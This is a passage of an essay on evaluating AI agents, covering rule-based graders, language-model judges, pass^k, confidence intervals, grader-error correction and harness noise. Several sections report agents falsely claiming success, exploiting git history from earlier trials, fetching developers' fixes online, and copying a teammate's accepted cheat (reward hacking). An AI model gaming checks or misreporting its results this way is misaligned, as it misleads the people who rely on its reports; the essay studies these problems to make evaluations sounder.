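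Converting an average score back into a pass or fail can make the problem worse. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows an earlier study in counting a ToolSandbox scenario as a success if its score exceeds 0.55. With three equal milestones, each of Q's failed runs scores 0.67, so all 100 of Q's runs would count as successes. Run C's calls can match only two of the three milestones in the permitted order, so it would also score 0.67 and pass, unless the scenario's author makes a refund before verification a minefield.

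Changing the scoring method can also reorder real models. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into stages at its milestones and scores each stage on qualities such as progress, safety and efficiency. On SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came last of four models when a judge scored whole runs, and second when the judge scored the same runs in stages. The whole-run scores were very noisy, so the ranking based on them may have been partly due to chance.

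After each stage, Shi and colleagues' method gives more weight to the qualities on which the agent has just done badly. That helps to find an agent's weaknesses, but it also scores agents with different weaknesses by different formulas. Shi and colleagues count the wider spread in the models' scores as an advantage, but a wider spread doesn't make the scores more accurate.

AgentPex restricts how far good marks can make up for bad ones. If C is the set of critical checks and each check i has a score Sᵢ and a weight wᵢ, the overall score is

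S = min(lowest Sᵢ in C, Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ)

An agent with a critical score of 20 therefore can't get more than 20 overall. Someone still has to decide which checks are critical. The share of runs that pass every important check is easier to interpret when comparing agents, while partial credit is more useful for finding where failed runs went wrong.

### Rules that punish a good new method

The main objection to writing rules in advance is that they can fail an agent that finds a legitimate method nobody had thought of. Suppose the shop introduces a link through which customers log in to confirm a return. An agent that sends the link fails if the specification requires a call to V, but it can pass if the specification requires that the customer's identity be established before any money moves. Requiring an effect instead of a specific tool therefore answers part of the objection, but someone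 still has to tell the grader that a login counts as verification.

Cao and colleagues found a case where a short list of forbidden events would be fairer than comparing the whole database. A customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a basic economy ticket. The agent correctly refuses to cancel it, change the flight or add insurance. It then offers her a new booking for $186, which the policy allows, and she accepts.

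The task's written assertions only forbid cancelling the old reservation or changing its flight, so they would accept the new booking. The database comparison would fail it, because the answer key contains no such booking. The run got full marks only because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message in which she agreed, so the agent never had a chance to book. The drawback of the short list of assertions is that it would also accept a booking she hadn't asked for.

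To avoid depending on one person's idea of the task, Shi and colleagues have a language model write several plans, then keep the milestones and orderings that appear in a majority of them. This removes the quirks of any single plan, but like inferring an order from successful runs, it can keep steps that are common but unnecessary and miss necessary steps that most plans leave out.

Badly chosen rules do more damage when developers also train agents on them. In experiments on τ-bench, *RLVP* (2026) penalised agents for breaking generic rules such as "confirm before calling". The agents soon learned to obey by not making the risky calls at all. Rules taken from the benchmark's airline policy, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, didn't have this effect, because an agent needs that information to make the right change. Even so, agents trained with these rules did no better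 on average than agents trained only on the outcome.

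## Language models as judges of trajectories

A program can check that one action came before another, but it can't determine whether an agent's email would mislead a customer. It also needs data to check, and many apps that agents operate don't give evaluators access to their internal state. In both cases, evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that reads a record of the run and decides whether the agent succeeded.

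### What a judge receives and returns

Every judge is given the task, and designs differ mainly in how much of the agent's run they include with it. For each step of a web agent's run, the record can include a screenshot, the page's accessibility tree (a text outline of its buttons, links and fields), the agent's stated reasoning and its action. A long run recorded in this detail is too much for many models to process, so a judge may be given only the list of actions and the last screenshot, or a summary written by another model.

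In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple judge for agents that operate Android phones. It receives the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots. Its instructions are to judge the outcome rather than the path, to accept a success partway through unless the agent later undid it, and to ignore mistakes that the agent corrected. It returns 1 or 0, a confidence level and a reason of one or two sentences.

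Under these instructions, runs C and D should both pass. If the shop wants C to fail, someone has to put its rule about identity checks into the prompt.

### With a reference, with a rubric, or with neither

A judge with a reference compares the run to a known correct answer, final state or trajectory. This works well for short answers, because a model can accept different wording. A reference trajectory is riskier, because the judge may mark run B down for opening the order first unless the prompt explains which differences matter.

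A rubric lists what the run has to achieve without prescribing the steps, but the judge can overlook anything the rubric omits. A judge with neither a rubric nor a reference to compare against has to infer from the task what success requires, and it can't enforce rules it hasn't been shown.

More guidance doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested a method in which a model writes its own rubric of necessary subgoals and then checks each one. Its accuracy was between 78.1 and 83.7 percent, depending on the model, compared with 84.9 to 90.9 percent for the simple judge without a rubric. A rubric written by experts might have done better.

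### TRACE's evidence bank

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, propose a way to judge the quality of an agent's path without a reference. Their method, TRACE, organises the run into an evidence bank before the judge assesses it:

1. After each tool call, TRACE adds an entry with the tool, the input and the result.
2. The judge compares each of the agent's thoughts with the entries collected before it. A thought that they don't support counts as a hallucination, even if the agent knew the fact from its training and was right.
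3. If a tool fails, the judge checks whether the agent acknowledges this and tries a sensible alternative. Kim and colleagues call this adaptivity.
4. If the final answer is correct, the judge picks out the smallest set of entries from which the answer follows.

If E is the whole bank and E_min is that smallest set, then

efficiency = |E_min| / |E|

Run D has six entries. If the judge keeps V, O, R and M, the efficiency is 4/6, or 0.67, which is also D's precision against the reference run. However, the judge doesn't need V, the identity check, to conclude that the item has been returned. It could discard V as unnecessary, and then an agent that skipped the check would get a better score. TRACE is therefore better suited to tasks in which the agent looks things up to answer a question than to tasks with safety checks.

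To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues inserted flaws into correct runs and measured how often the judge identified them. On unnecessary steps, GPT-4.1 was 94.2 percent accurate with the evidence bank and 81.5 percent accurate when it read the whole run instead. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, improved from 55.7 to 70.5 percent with the bank. On a second dataset, the larger models gained less than two points from the bank, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with it. Inserted flaws are also probably easier to spot than the ones agents produce themselves.

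On real runs, the judges didn't always agree. Claude Sonnet 4's adaptivity score as an agent ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 across four judges. That range is wider than the gap between its average of 0.88 and GPT-4.1's average of 0.81.

### How judges compare with experts

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs by web agents on tasks from five benchmarks. They then tested 12 judges and the benchmarks' own written rules against the experts' labels. A grader's precision is the share of the runs it passed that were really successful, and its recall is the share of the really successful runs that it passed.

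The written rules had a recall of 55.9 percent. In one task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gives this answer in a full sentence fails. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, had a higher recall of 83.1 percent, but its precision was 69.8 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the rules. About three in ten of the runs it passed had failed.

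These are the success rates on WebArena according to each:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated every agent's success here, and the rules understated it. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. On a set of workplace tasks, however, the judge understated the success of two of the four agents.

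Some of the errors occurred because judges believed the agent. One user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but described it as the requested item, and a judge without screenshots accepted this. Another user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

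Later results look much better. Wang, Gu and colleagues collected 931 human-labeled runs from six mobile benchmarks and combined six judging methods with five models, giving 30 judges. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4 to 90.9 percent. The simple judge was the most accurate, at 90.9 percent with Gemini 3 Flash and 90.8 percent with GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5-mini, it used about a sixth as many tokens as the most elaborate method.

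The GPT-5-mini version had a precision of 88.3 percent, far above the 69.8 percent of the best web judge. But precision also depends on how many of the runs were successes. From the published figures, we can work out that this judge passed 95.1 percent of the successful runs and about 14 percent of the failed ones. In the mobile collection, 53 percent of the runs had succeeded. Suppose only 25 percent had, which is close to the average of the expert success rates that Lù and colleagues list. With the same error rates, the judge's precision would be

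0.25 × 0.951 / (0.25 × 0.951 + 0.75 × 0.141) ≈ 0.69

This is almost the same as the 2025 figure. Judges may well have improved since then, but the difference in precision doesn't prove it.

### Why the mobile judges were wrong

Wang, Gu and colleagues studied the runs that at least four of the five existing methods misjudged to find out why. They found that GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL failed in opposite ways.

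With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were false fails. The most common cause, in 12 runs, was that the judges relied on the last screenshot and missed evidence that the agent had finished the task earlier. In nine runs the judges didn't recognise an unfamiliar sign of success, and in seven they missed a change that the screenshots didn't show.

With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 cases were false passes. In 27 of those runs, the judges overlooked a condition, such as that a parking lot had to be the nearest one. They accepted partly finished work in another 27 and a screen that only looked right in the other 17.

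More screenshots help with the first cause. Giving the simple judge up to 48 of them instead of only the last one raised its accuracy by two to seven points, depending on the model. Screenshots can't help if the agent changed a setting that never appears on the screen.

An evaluator can also let several judges vote, and choose which kind of error to accept by setting how many votes a pass requires. With GPT-5-mini, requiring votes from three of the six methods gave 90.0 percent precision and 93.3 percent recall. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1 percent but cut recall to 67.4 percent.

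### False claims of success

An agent's claim that it processed a refund is easy for a judge to read but may be false. In the τ²-bench runs that Advani examined, such claims were common in failed airline and retail runs but rare in failed telecom runs. On AppWorld, the agent records its own success or failure in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Two agent designs that sometimes admit failure recorded success in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs for which they recorded a verdict.

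Advani then tested whether judges could tell false claims of success from real successes. Five models, each with five prompts, assessed a sample of 295 τ²-bench runs. The measure is how often a judge rates a false claim as more suspicious than a real success, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani withheld the agent's closing message. With the message it scored 0.58, which suggests that the confident ending misled it. When Advani gave it the complete transcript and the task's full specification, including the expected actions, it still scored only 0.63.

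A simple classifier did better. It counts words and word pairs, and learns from labelled runs which of these tend to accompany false claims. It scored 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data.

The classifier's practical advantage over the best judge is hard to measure from the published figures. According to Advani, if each method flags 10 percent of the runs for human review, the classifier finds 72 percent of the false claims and the judge finds 13 percent. False claims made up 50 percent of the runs the classifier flagged and 58 percent of those the judge flagged. These figures are consistent only if false claims made up about 7 percent of all the classifier's runs but about 45 percent of the judge's. When 45 of 100 runs are false claims, even a perfect judge that flags ten runs can find only 22 percent of them, so the 72 and 13 percent can't be compared directly.

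The classifier also transfers poorly between settings. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, it scored between 0.66 and 0.70, not much better than the best judge. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the best version recovered to about 0.8.

On AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but this is weak evidence about how well judges work. The judges saw only the names of the calls, without the results. More importantly, the prompt asked whether the agent had completed its task, but every run in the sample had failed, and half of the agents had admitted it. A perfect judge would therefore have answered no with equal confidence every time and scored 0.5.

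### A judge that caught one problem in five

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the judge attached to an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The conversations came from a test program rather than real customers, and most had five to nine customer messages. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the judge's automatic pass or fail verdict caught two of them. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the verdict caught none. Across all batches, they estimate that the verdict caught about 18 percent of the recurring problems.

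The system sometimes caught mistakes visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It missed most problems that only show up across several turns. For example, a customer asks for the total, asks two questions about caffeine, and then says to confirm the order. To detect that the agent has lost track of the order, the judge has to connect the last message with a proposal three turns earlier.

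Much of the problem was in the software around the language model, although the paper's title suggests that the model itself failed. The judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug, which it did in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. The rubric had no category for such problems, so the judge scored 113 of them under brand voice. Neither the scores nor the notes affected the verdict, because a conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

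Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often noticed the defects but the system discarded its observations. This is plausible, but they didn't check how many of the 125 notes were right. When two people independently reviewed 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, one found defects in 15 (19 percent) and the other in 9 (11 percent). The judge wrote a note on 57 percent of its conversations. Unless the two samples differ a lot, many of those notes were false alarms, and counting them toward the verdict would have failed many good conversations.

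### Judging each step against subgoals

A single verdict on a long run doesn't show how far the agent got. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each of 305 desktop tasks into subgoals that the agent has to complete in order, about nine per task. In a small example from its guidelines, the agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name.

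The judge reads the whole run in one request, which can include hundreds of screenshots. For every step, it answers four questions:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on?
2. Can the agent complete that subgoal in this environment?
3. Does the step make progress on it?
4. Does the step complete it?

If the agent clicks the button for a new slide and the slide appears, the step targets the second subgoal and completes it. If the button is missing because of a bug, the subgoal isn't feasible, and the step can't count as progress.

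Human annotators labelled every step, and reviewers independently labelled the same steps. The table shows how well the reviewers and the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, matched the annotators' labels. The first four rows use macro-F1, which weights the yes and no labels equally even if one is rare.

| What is labelled | Judge | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal that the step targets | 97.0 | 98.4 |
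| Feasibility | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Completion | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Subgoals with the right final status | 94.1% | 95.6% |

The judge is therefore nearly as reliable as a person at recognising finished work, but much worse at recognising that a step can't be done. The annotators marked 15.3 percent of the steps as infeasible and the judge marked only 5.1 percent, so it found at most a third of the steps they marked.

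Small errors on subgoals also add up, because the benchmark's main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completes every feasible subgoal. If the judge's errors were independent, it would judge all nine subgoals of a typical task correctly about 58 percent of the time (0.941⁹). The real figure is probably higher, since errors are likely to cluster in the same runs. Still, the judge is not accurate enough to show that Claude Opus 4.8, which leads the benchmark with 77.7 percent, is better than Claude Opus 5, which has 75.7 percent.

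GPT-5.6 Sol also graded its own runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that its grades placed it below four other models, but this rules out only a bias large enough to put it first.

The step labels are more useful for finding out what went wrong. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to the task, which a check of the final files would not have shown.

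### High accuracy and low detection

About half of the mobile runs failed. Failures may be much rarer in a deployed agent, and accuracy is then a poor measure of whether a judge finds them. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 returns and gets 20 wrong. The table compares three judges, the third of which has the error rates of the GPT-5-mini judge from the mobile study.

| Judge | Failures caught, of 20 | Good runs flagged, of 980 | Accuracy |
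|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every run | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Catches one failure in five | 4 | 5 | 97.9% |
| Mobile judge | 17 | 48 | 94.9% |

The most accurate judge is useless, while the mobile judge finds most of the failures but has the lowest accuracy. Its accuracy is low because 48 of the 65 runs it flags are good, so a person would have to check all 65 to find the 17 real failures.

This happened when Lù and colleagues also asked their web judges whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause unintended side effects. One version of the GPT-4o mini judge caught 71 percent of the runs that contained such actions, but only 7 percent of its warnings were right.

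A judge's detection rate and its false alarm rate are therefore both more informative than its accuracy. Measuring the detection rate requires a sample with enough failures in it, and people also have to read some of the runs that the judge passed. (A judge that never flags anything leaves no signal from which to estimate the true failure rate.)

### When a state check should overrule the judge

A model judge is good enough when its input contains the evidence it needs and an occasional error does little harm. It can check whether a sentence names the right national park, pick out suspicious runs for a person to read, or separate clearly better agents from worse ones. Across 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, the most accurate mobile judge ranked success rates in nearly the same order as human labels (rank correlation 0.97).

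An evaluation should check the database to determine whether a refund exists, because a judge that reads "your refund has been processed" can only assess how believable the message is. On the AndroidWorld part of the mobile study, a program that checked the phone's state was right in 98.6 percent of the cases it passed, compared with 86.9 percent for the GPT-5-mini judge. Agents trained with rewards from the program completed 54.6 percent of the easier tasks, compared with 45.4 percent for those trained with rewards from that judge.

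However, the program rejected 12.8 percent of real successes, while the judge rejected only 6.4 percent. When the program fails a run and the judge passes it, someone should therefore look for a fault in the program, as in the national park example, but the fail should stand until they find one.

Some newer methods mentioned by Wang, Gu and colleagues let the judge query the environment directly. This could have caught some of the invisible changes on the phones if the judge had made the right queries. In the invented shop, the right queries are known in advance, so a program can look up the refund and check that V came before R, and the judge only has to read the email.

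## Repeated trials, unstable environments and the reported score

Even with a perfect grader, one trial of a task reveals little about an agent. An agent that gets the shop's return right three times out of four will usually pass a single trial, so one pass can't distinguish it from an agent that never fails. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software, one agent's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although every run started from an identical state.

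Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation between runs but doesn't remove it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating each setup ten times. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its next word) to zero didn't help, because rounding and scheduling in the software that runs the models still cause small differences. The standard deviation of a run's score was often around 1.5 points. The difference between two runs of the same agent then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be chance.

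### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because customer service has to work consistently. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the usual estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

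where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n trials. Suppose an agent attempts the return eight times and succeeds six times. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight trials. Two failures can't fill a group of three, so every group contains a success, and pass@3 is 1 − 0/56 = 1. Only 20 groups contain nothing but successes, so pass^3 is 20/56, or about 0.36.

Both numbers are rough. An agent with a true success rate of 75 percent fails three times in a row 1.6 percent of the time, so an estimate of 1 doesn't mean that success is certain. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a formula for the standard error of the pass^3 estimate, which is about 0.27 for such an agent after eight trials. With so few trials per task, the estimate is useful only as an average over many tasks.

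Cubing the observed success rate gives a different answer, (6/8)³ ≈ 0.42, and on average this shortcut overstates pass^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses it because the standard estimate is zero whenever an agent has fewer than k successes, and so can't distinguish between agents on hard tasks. Published pass^k scores are comparable only if they come from the same estimator.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent. A programmer with good tests can generate five patches and keep one that works, but if the tests are weak, each extra patch is another chance for a wrong one to pass. A customer who asks a shop's agent to process a return gets only one attempt, and other customers' successful returns don't help if it fails.

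The two measures also show how failures are spread across tasks, which the average success rate hides:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

An evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because cubing the overall 50 percent success rate would give 12.5 percent for both agents.

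The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), two models attempted each of 25 banking tasks eight times. A Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while a Claude Opus model solved 17 at least once and six all eight times. Gemini therefore leads on pass@8, by 76 to 68 percent, and Opus leads on pass^8, by 24 to 0 percent.

Comparing results at several values of k can also show how a new model has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. Its single-attempt success rate rose by about nine points, but pass@20 hardly changed. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

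Anthropic says that if good models never solve a task in 100 trials, the task is usually broken.

### Confidence intervals when trials are grouped by task

Twenty trials on each of 20 tasks produce 400 results, but they are not 400 independent pieces of evidence about how an agent handles tasks of this kind. If the benchmark happens to contain easy tasks, repeating them won't correct that. With M tasks and n trials of each, the standard error of the average score is

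SE = √((τ² + w/n) / M)

Here τ² is the variance of the agent's true success rates across tasks, and w/n is the variance in a task's score due to chance, averaged over tasks. Running more trials per task reduces only w/n, while adding tasks reduces the contribution of both terms.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated this case and got an average score of 48 percent. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95 percent interval from about 43 to 53 percent. Grouping them by task gives a standard error of 7.3 points and an interval from 34 to 63 percent. The grouped standard error is the standard deviation of the 20 task averages (about 33 points) divided by √20.

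The wide interval applies to claims about similar tasks in general. For a claim about only these 20 tasks, the differences between tasks don't add to the uncertainty, and the standard error is 2.0 points. Evaluators should therefore state which claim a published interval is for.

An evaluator with a fixed budget usually learns more about the average score from new tasks than from repeats. If true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, as in the simulation, the formula gives these expected standard errors for 400 trials:

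| Tasks | Trials per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

One trial per task isn't enough to estimate pass^k, so an evaluator who cares about consistency has to use fewer tasks or pay for more trials.

Tasks can form groups too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, discusses reading tests with several questions about the same passage, and shows that ignoring such groups makes confidence intervals too narrow. The tasks in SWE-bench come from only 12 projects, so an agent that does well on one Django task may also do well on other Django tasks.

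When two agents attempt the same tasks, their results are best compared task by task, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. Even then, small benchmarks can reliably detect only large differences. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, calculated that a comparison on 45 hard SWE-bench tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

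A leaderboard involves many such comparisons. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, and if all 30 were equally good, about 22 pairs would still appear significantly different at the usual 5 percent threshold. The software package *evalci* (2026) adjusts for this by counting every comparison, including those nobody intends to report.

The usual formulas also fail when an agent passes every trial. Eight successes in eight trials give an estimated standard error of zero for that task, but an agent with a true success rate of 90 percent would also pass all eight 43 percent of the time.

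### Correcting a score for grader error

More trials don't remove the grader's mistakes. If the evaluator knows how often the grader errs, however, they can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. Suppose the grader passes a share s of the good runs and fails a share t of the bad ones. If the true success rate is p, the observed rate is

observed = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

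p = (observed + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

If the grader passes 62 percent of runs, s = 0.95 and t = 0.80, the estimate is 0.42/0.75, or 56 percent. As a check, if 56 of 100 runs are good, the grader passes about 53 of them and 9 of the 44 bad ones, for a total of 62.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only under some conditions:

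- s + t must be greater than 1, or the grader is no better than guessing.
- The evaluator must measure s and t on runs that people have checked, and the grader must err at the same rates on the runs being scored.
- The error rates and the score must refer to the same unit, such as a whole run.

Zhang and colleagues could not meet the last two conditions for their ordering agent. They knew roughly what share of recurring problems their judge caught, but not what share of defective conversations, and they hadn't measured its false alarms. If a judge catches 20 percent of defective conversations and flags 10 percent of all conversations, the true defect rate is 50 percent if there are no false alarms, but 33 percent if the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of good conversations. Their judge also missed some kinds of problems more than others, so its detection rate would change with the mix of problems.

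The error rates are estimates too. If t = 0.80 comes from 50 bad runs, its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.89, and the corrected score could be from 47 to 61 percent. Dividing by s + t − 1 = 0.75 also makes the sampling error of the observed score a third larger.

Using the same correction for every agent can be misleading. Suppose a second agent also scores 62 percent, but its closing messages are so convincing that the judge marks only 60 percent of its failed runs as failures. Its true success rate is then 0.22/0.55, or 40 percent, but the shared correction gives 56 percent, the same as for the first agent. A shared correction also can't fix a wrong ranking, because it widens the gaps between agents without changing their order.

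Such differences between agents do occur. The web judge tested by Lù and colleagues overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate much more than GPT-4o's. Grading programs can also favor some agents over others. Anthropic describes tasks in a METR benchmark where agents were told to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only those that exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions and stopped at that score, as Claude did, were marked as failing. Evaluators comparing agents should therefore measure s and t separately for each, even though that means checking more runs by hand.

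Grader errors can also distort pass^k much more than they distort the average score. If a grader randomly fails 5 percent of good runs, an agent that never makes a mistake has an average score of 95 percent but a pass^8 of 66 percent. If the grader instead always fails the same 5 percent of tasks, both scores are 95 percent.

### How much the agent harness matters

Part of any difference between two models' scores may come from the agent harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. This gap is larger than reruns normally produce.

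Liu and Han found much smaller effects when they ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, repeating runs of each model. No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hard tasks, switching the harness changed the result on a median of 13 percent of tasks. Rerunning the same setup also changed 13 percent, while switching the model changed 26 percent.

There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on the larger set of tasks, probably at least partly because OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

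Dan and colleagues got a similar result with three open-weight models in three harnesses on their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Differences between tasks explained 32 percent of the variance in results, the model 2.7 percent and the harness 0.3 percent. Even so, two of the harnesses caused false failures because they gave the agent a different version of Node from the one the grader used, and in 13 trials the grader crashed on what the agent had built.

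Some of the largest published gaps may therefore reflect poor integration between a harness and the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a case in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one. Other gaps are too uncertain to interpret. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on 15 τ-bench tasks ranged from 40.0 to 66.7 percent across four harnesses. That is a difference of four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two of them.

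Readers often can't tell which setup produced a score. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) shows that companies fill their launch tables with results from different sources. On AutomationBench, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5 at 26.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6 percent, while Meta listed them at 50.3 and 46.7 percent. Opus 5 leads in both tables, but a reader who compared its score in Anthropic's table with GPT-5.6 Sol's score in Meta's would find Opus 5 about 20 points behind.

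### Time, memory and lost trials

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one agent harness and varied only the computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits on memory and processing power than when the system stopped any run that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

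Up to about three times the recommended resources, fewer runs crashed, but the score stayed within the noise because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that raised the score by letting the agent use methods that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which under tight limits uses up the memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. The limits therefore affect which model looks better, and neither tight nor generous limits are the correct setting. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much raised scores by only 1.54 points.

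Time limits also affect scores. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing both time and memory limits raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks. Slow responses from the model's provider used up some of the time allowed. When several trials ran at once, they shared the network connection, so each took longer to download the software it needed. Anthropic has noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably for similar reasons, but hasn't measured the effect.

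Benchmark developers can set resource limits that barely affect scores. Terminal-Bench did this for version 4.0 by first running the tasks with far more resources than they needed, and that version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

Some trials will still fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, and benchmarks handle these failures in different ways. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs interrupted by outside failures, but counts those in which the agent ran out of memory. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) repeats interrupted runs, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts them as failures. If 58 of 1,000 trials crash and 600 succeed, the score is 60.0 percent when crashes count as failures and 63.7 percent when they are excluded.

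Leaving crashed trials out of the score favours the agent if the crashes happen mostly on tasks it would have failed, as in Anthropic's experiment. Repeating those trials avoids this bias as long as the crashes were unrelated to what the agent was doing. Evaluators should apply the same rule to every agent and report the number of crashed trials next to the score.

### Services that change and simulated users who err

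An agent that can reach the internet doesn't face the same task every time, because software packages get new versions, websites change, and services go offline. Buchanan and colleagues list this kind of drift among the defects that build up in a benchmark after its release. Liu and Han had to drop eight of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because grading them required a public web service.

Live network access can also change what a benchmark measures. In 71 percent of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials in Liu and Han's early runs, the agent fetched the developers' fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model. Because OpenCode normally downloads a search program the first time it needs one, they then had to install it in advance. Otherwise, OpenCode would have seemed worse for a reason its users would never encounter.

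Simulated users also add variation, because their replies differ from trial to trial. This is useful, since real customers vary too, but a simulated user can make mistakes. It might give the wrong order number, agree to something its instructions tell it to refuse, or end the conversation before the agent has finished.

Such mistakes can help or hurt the agent. In the airline task with the family emergency, the simulated customer ended the conversation early, which kept the agent from failing. The rate of mistakes is hard to estimate. The low figure that Chuang and colleagues report comes from a model judge and covers only invented facts, which are just one kind of mistake a simulated user can make.

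Using the same simulated user for all agents removes one difference between their tests, but that user may still favor some agents over others. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user throughout and was also one of the agents tested. An agent that asks long or unusual questions may also confuse the simulated user more often than one that asks simple questions. Evaluators should therefore read some successful and some failed conversations from each agent, and check whether the agent or the simulated user caused each failure.

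### Keeping trials apart

Confidence intervals and pass^k both assume that the trials of a task are independent. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history left by earlier trials. A later success then partly reflects an earlier trial's work, so eight such successes are weaker evidence than eight independent ones. A shared fault, such as a machine with too little memory, can instead make many trials fail together.

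Each trial should therefore start with a new agent and a clean copy of the environment, without files, caches or results from other trials. If trials run at the same time, each also needs its own share of memory and processing power.

Independence matters even more when agents can see how other agents' work was graded. In one experiment in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. If trials share such a record, one early cheat can lead to a long series of passes, and an interval that treats the trials as independent will be far too narrow. Models also differ in how readily they copy cheats (Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments), so the ranking may also be less reliable.

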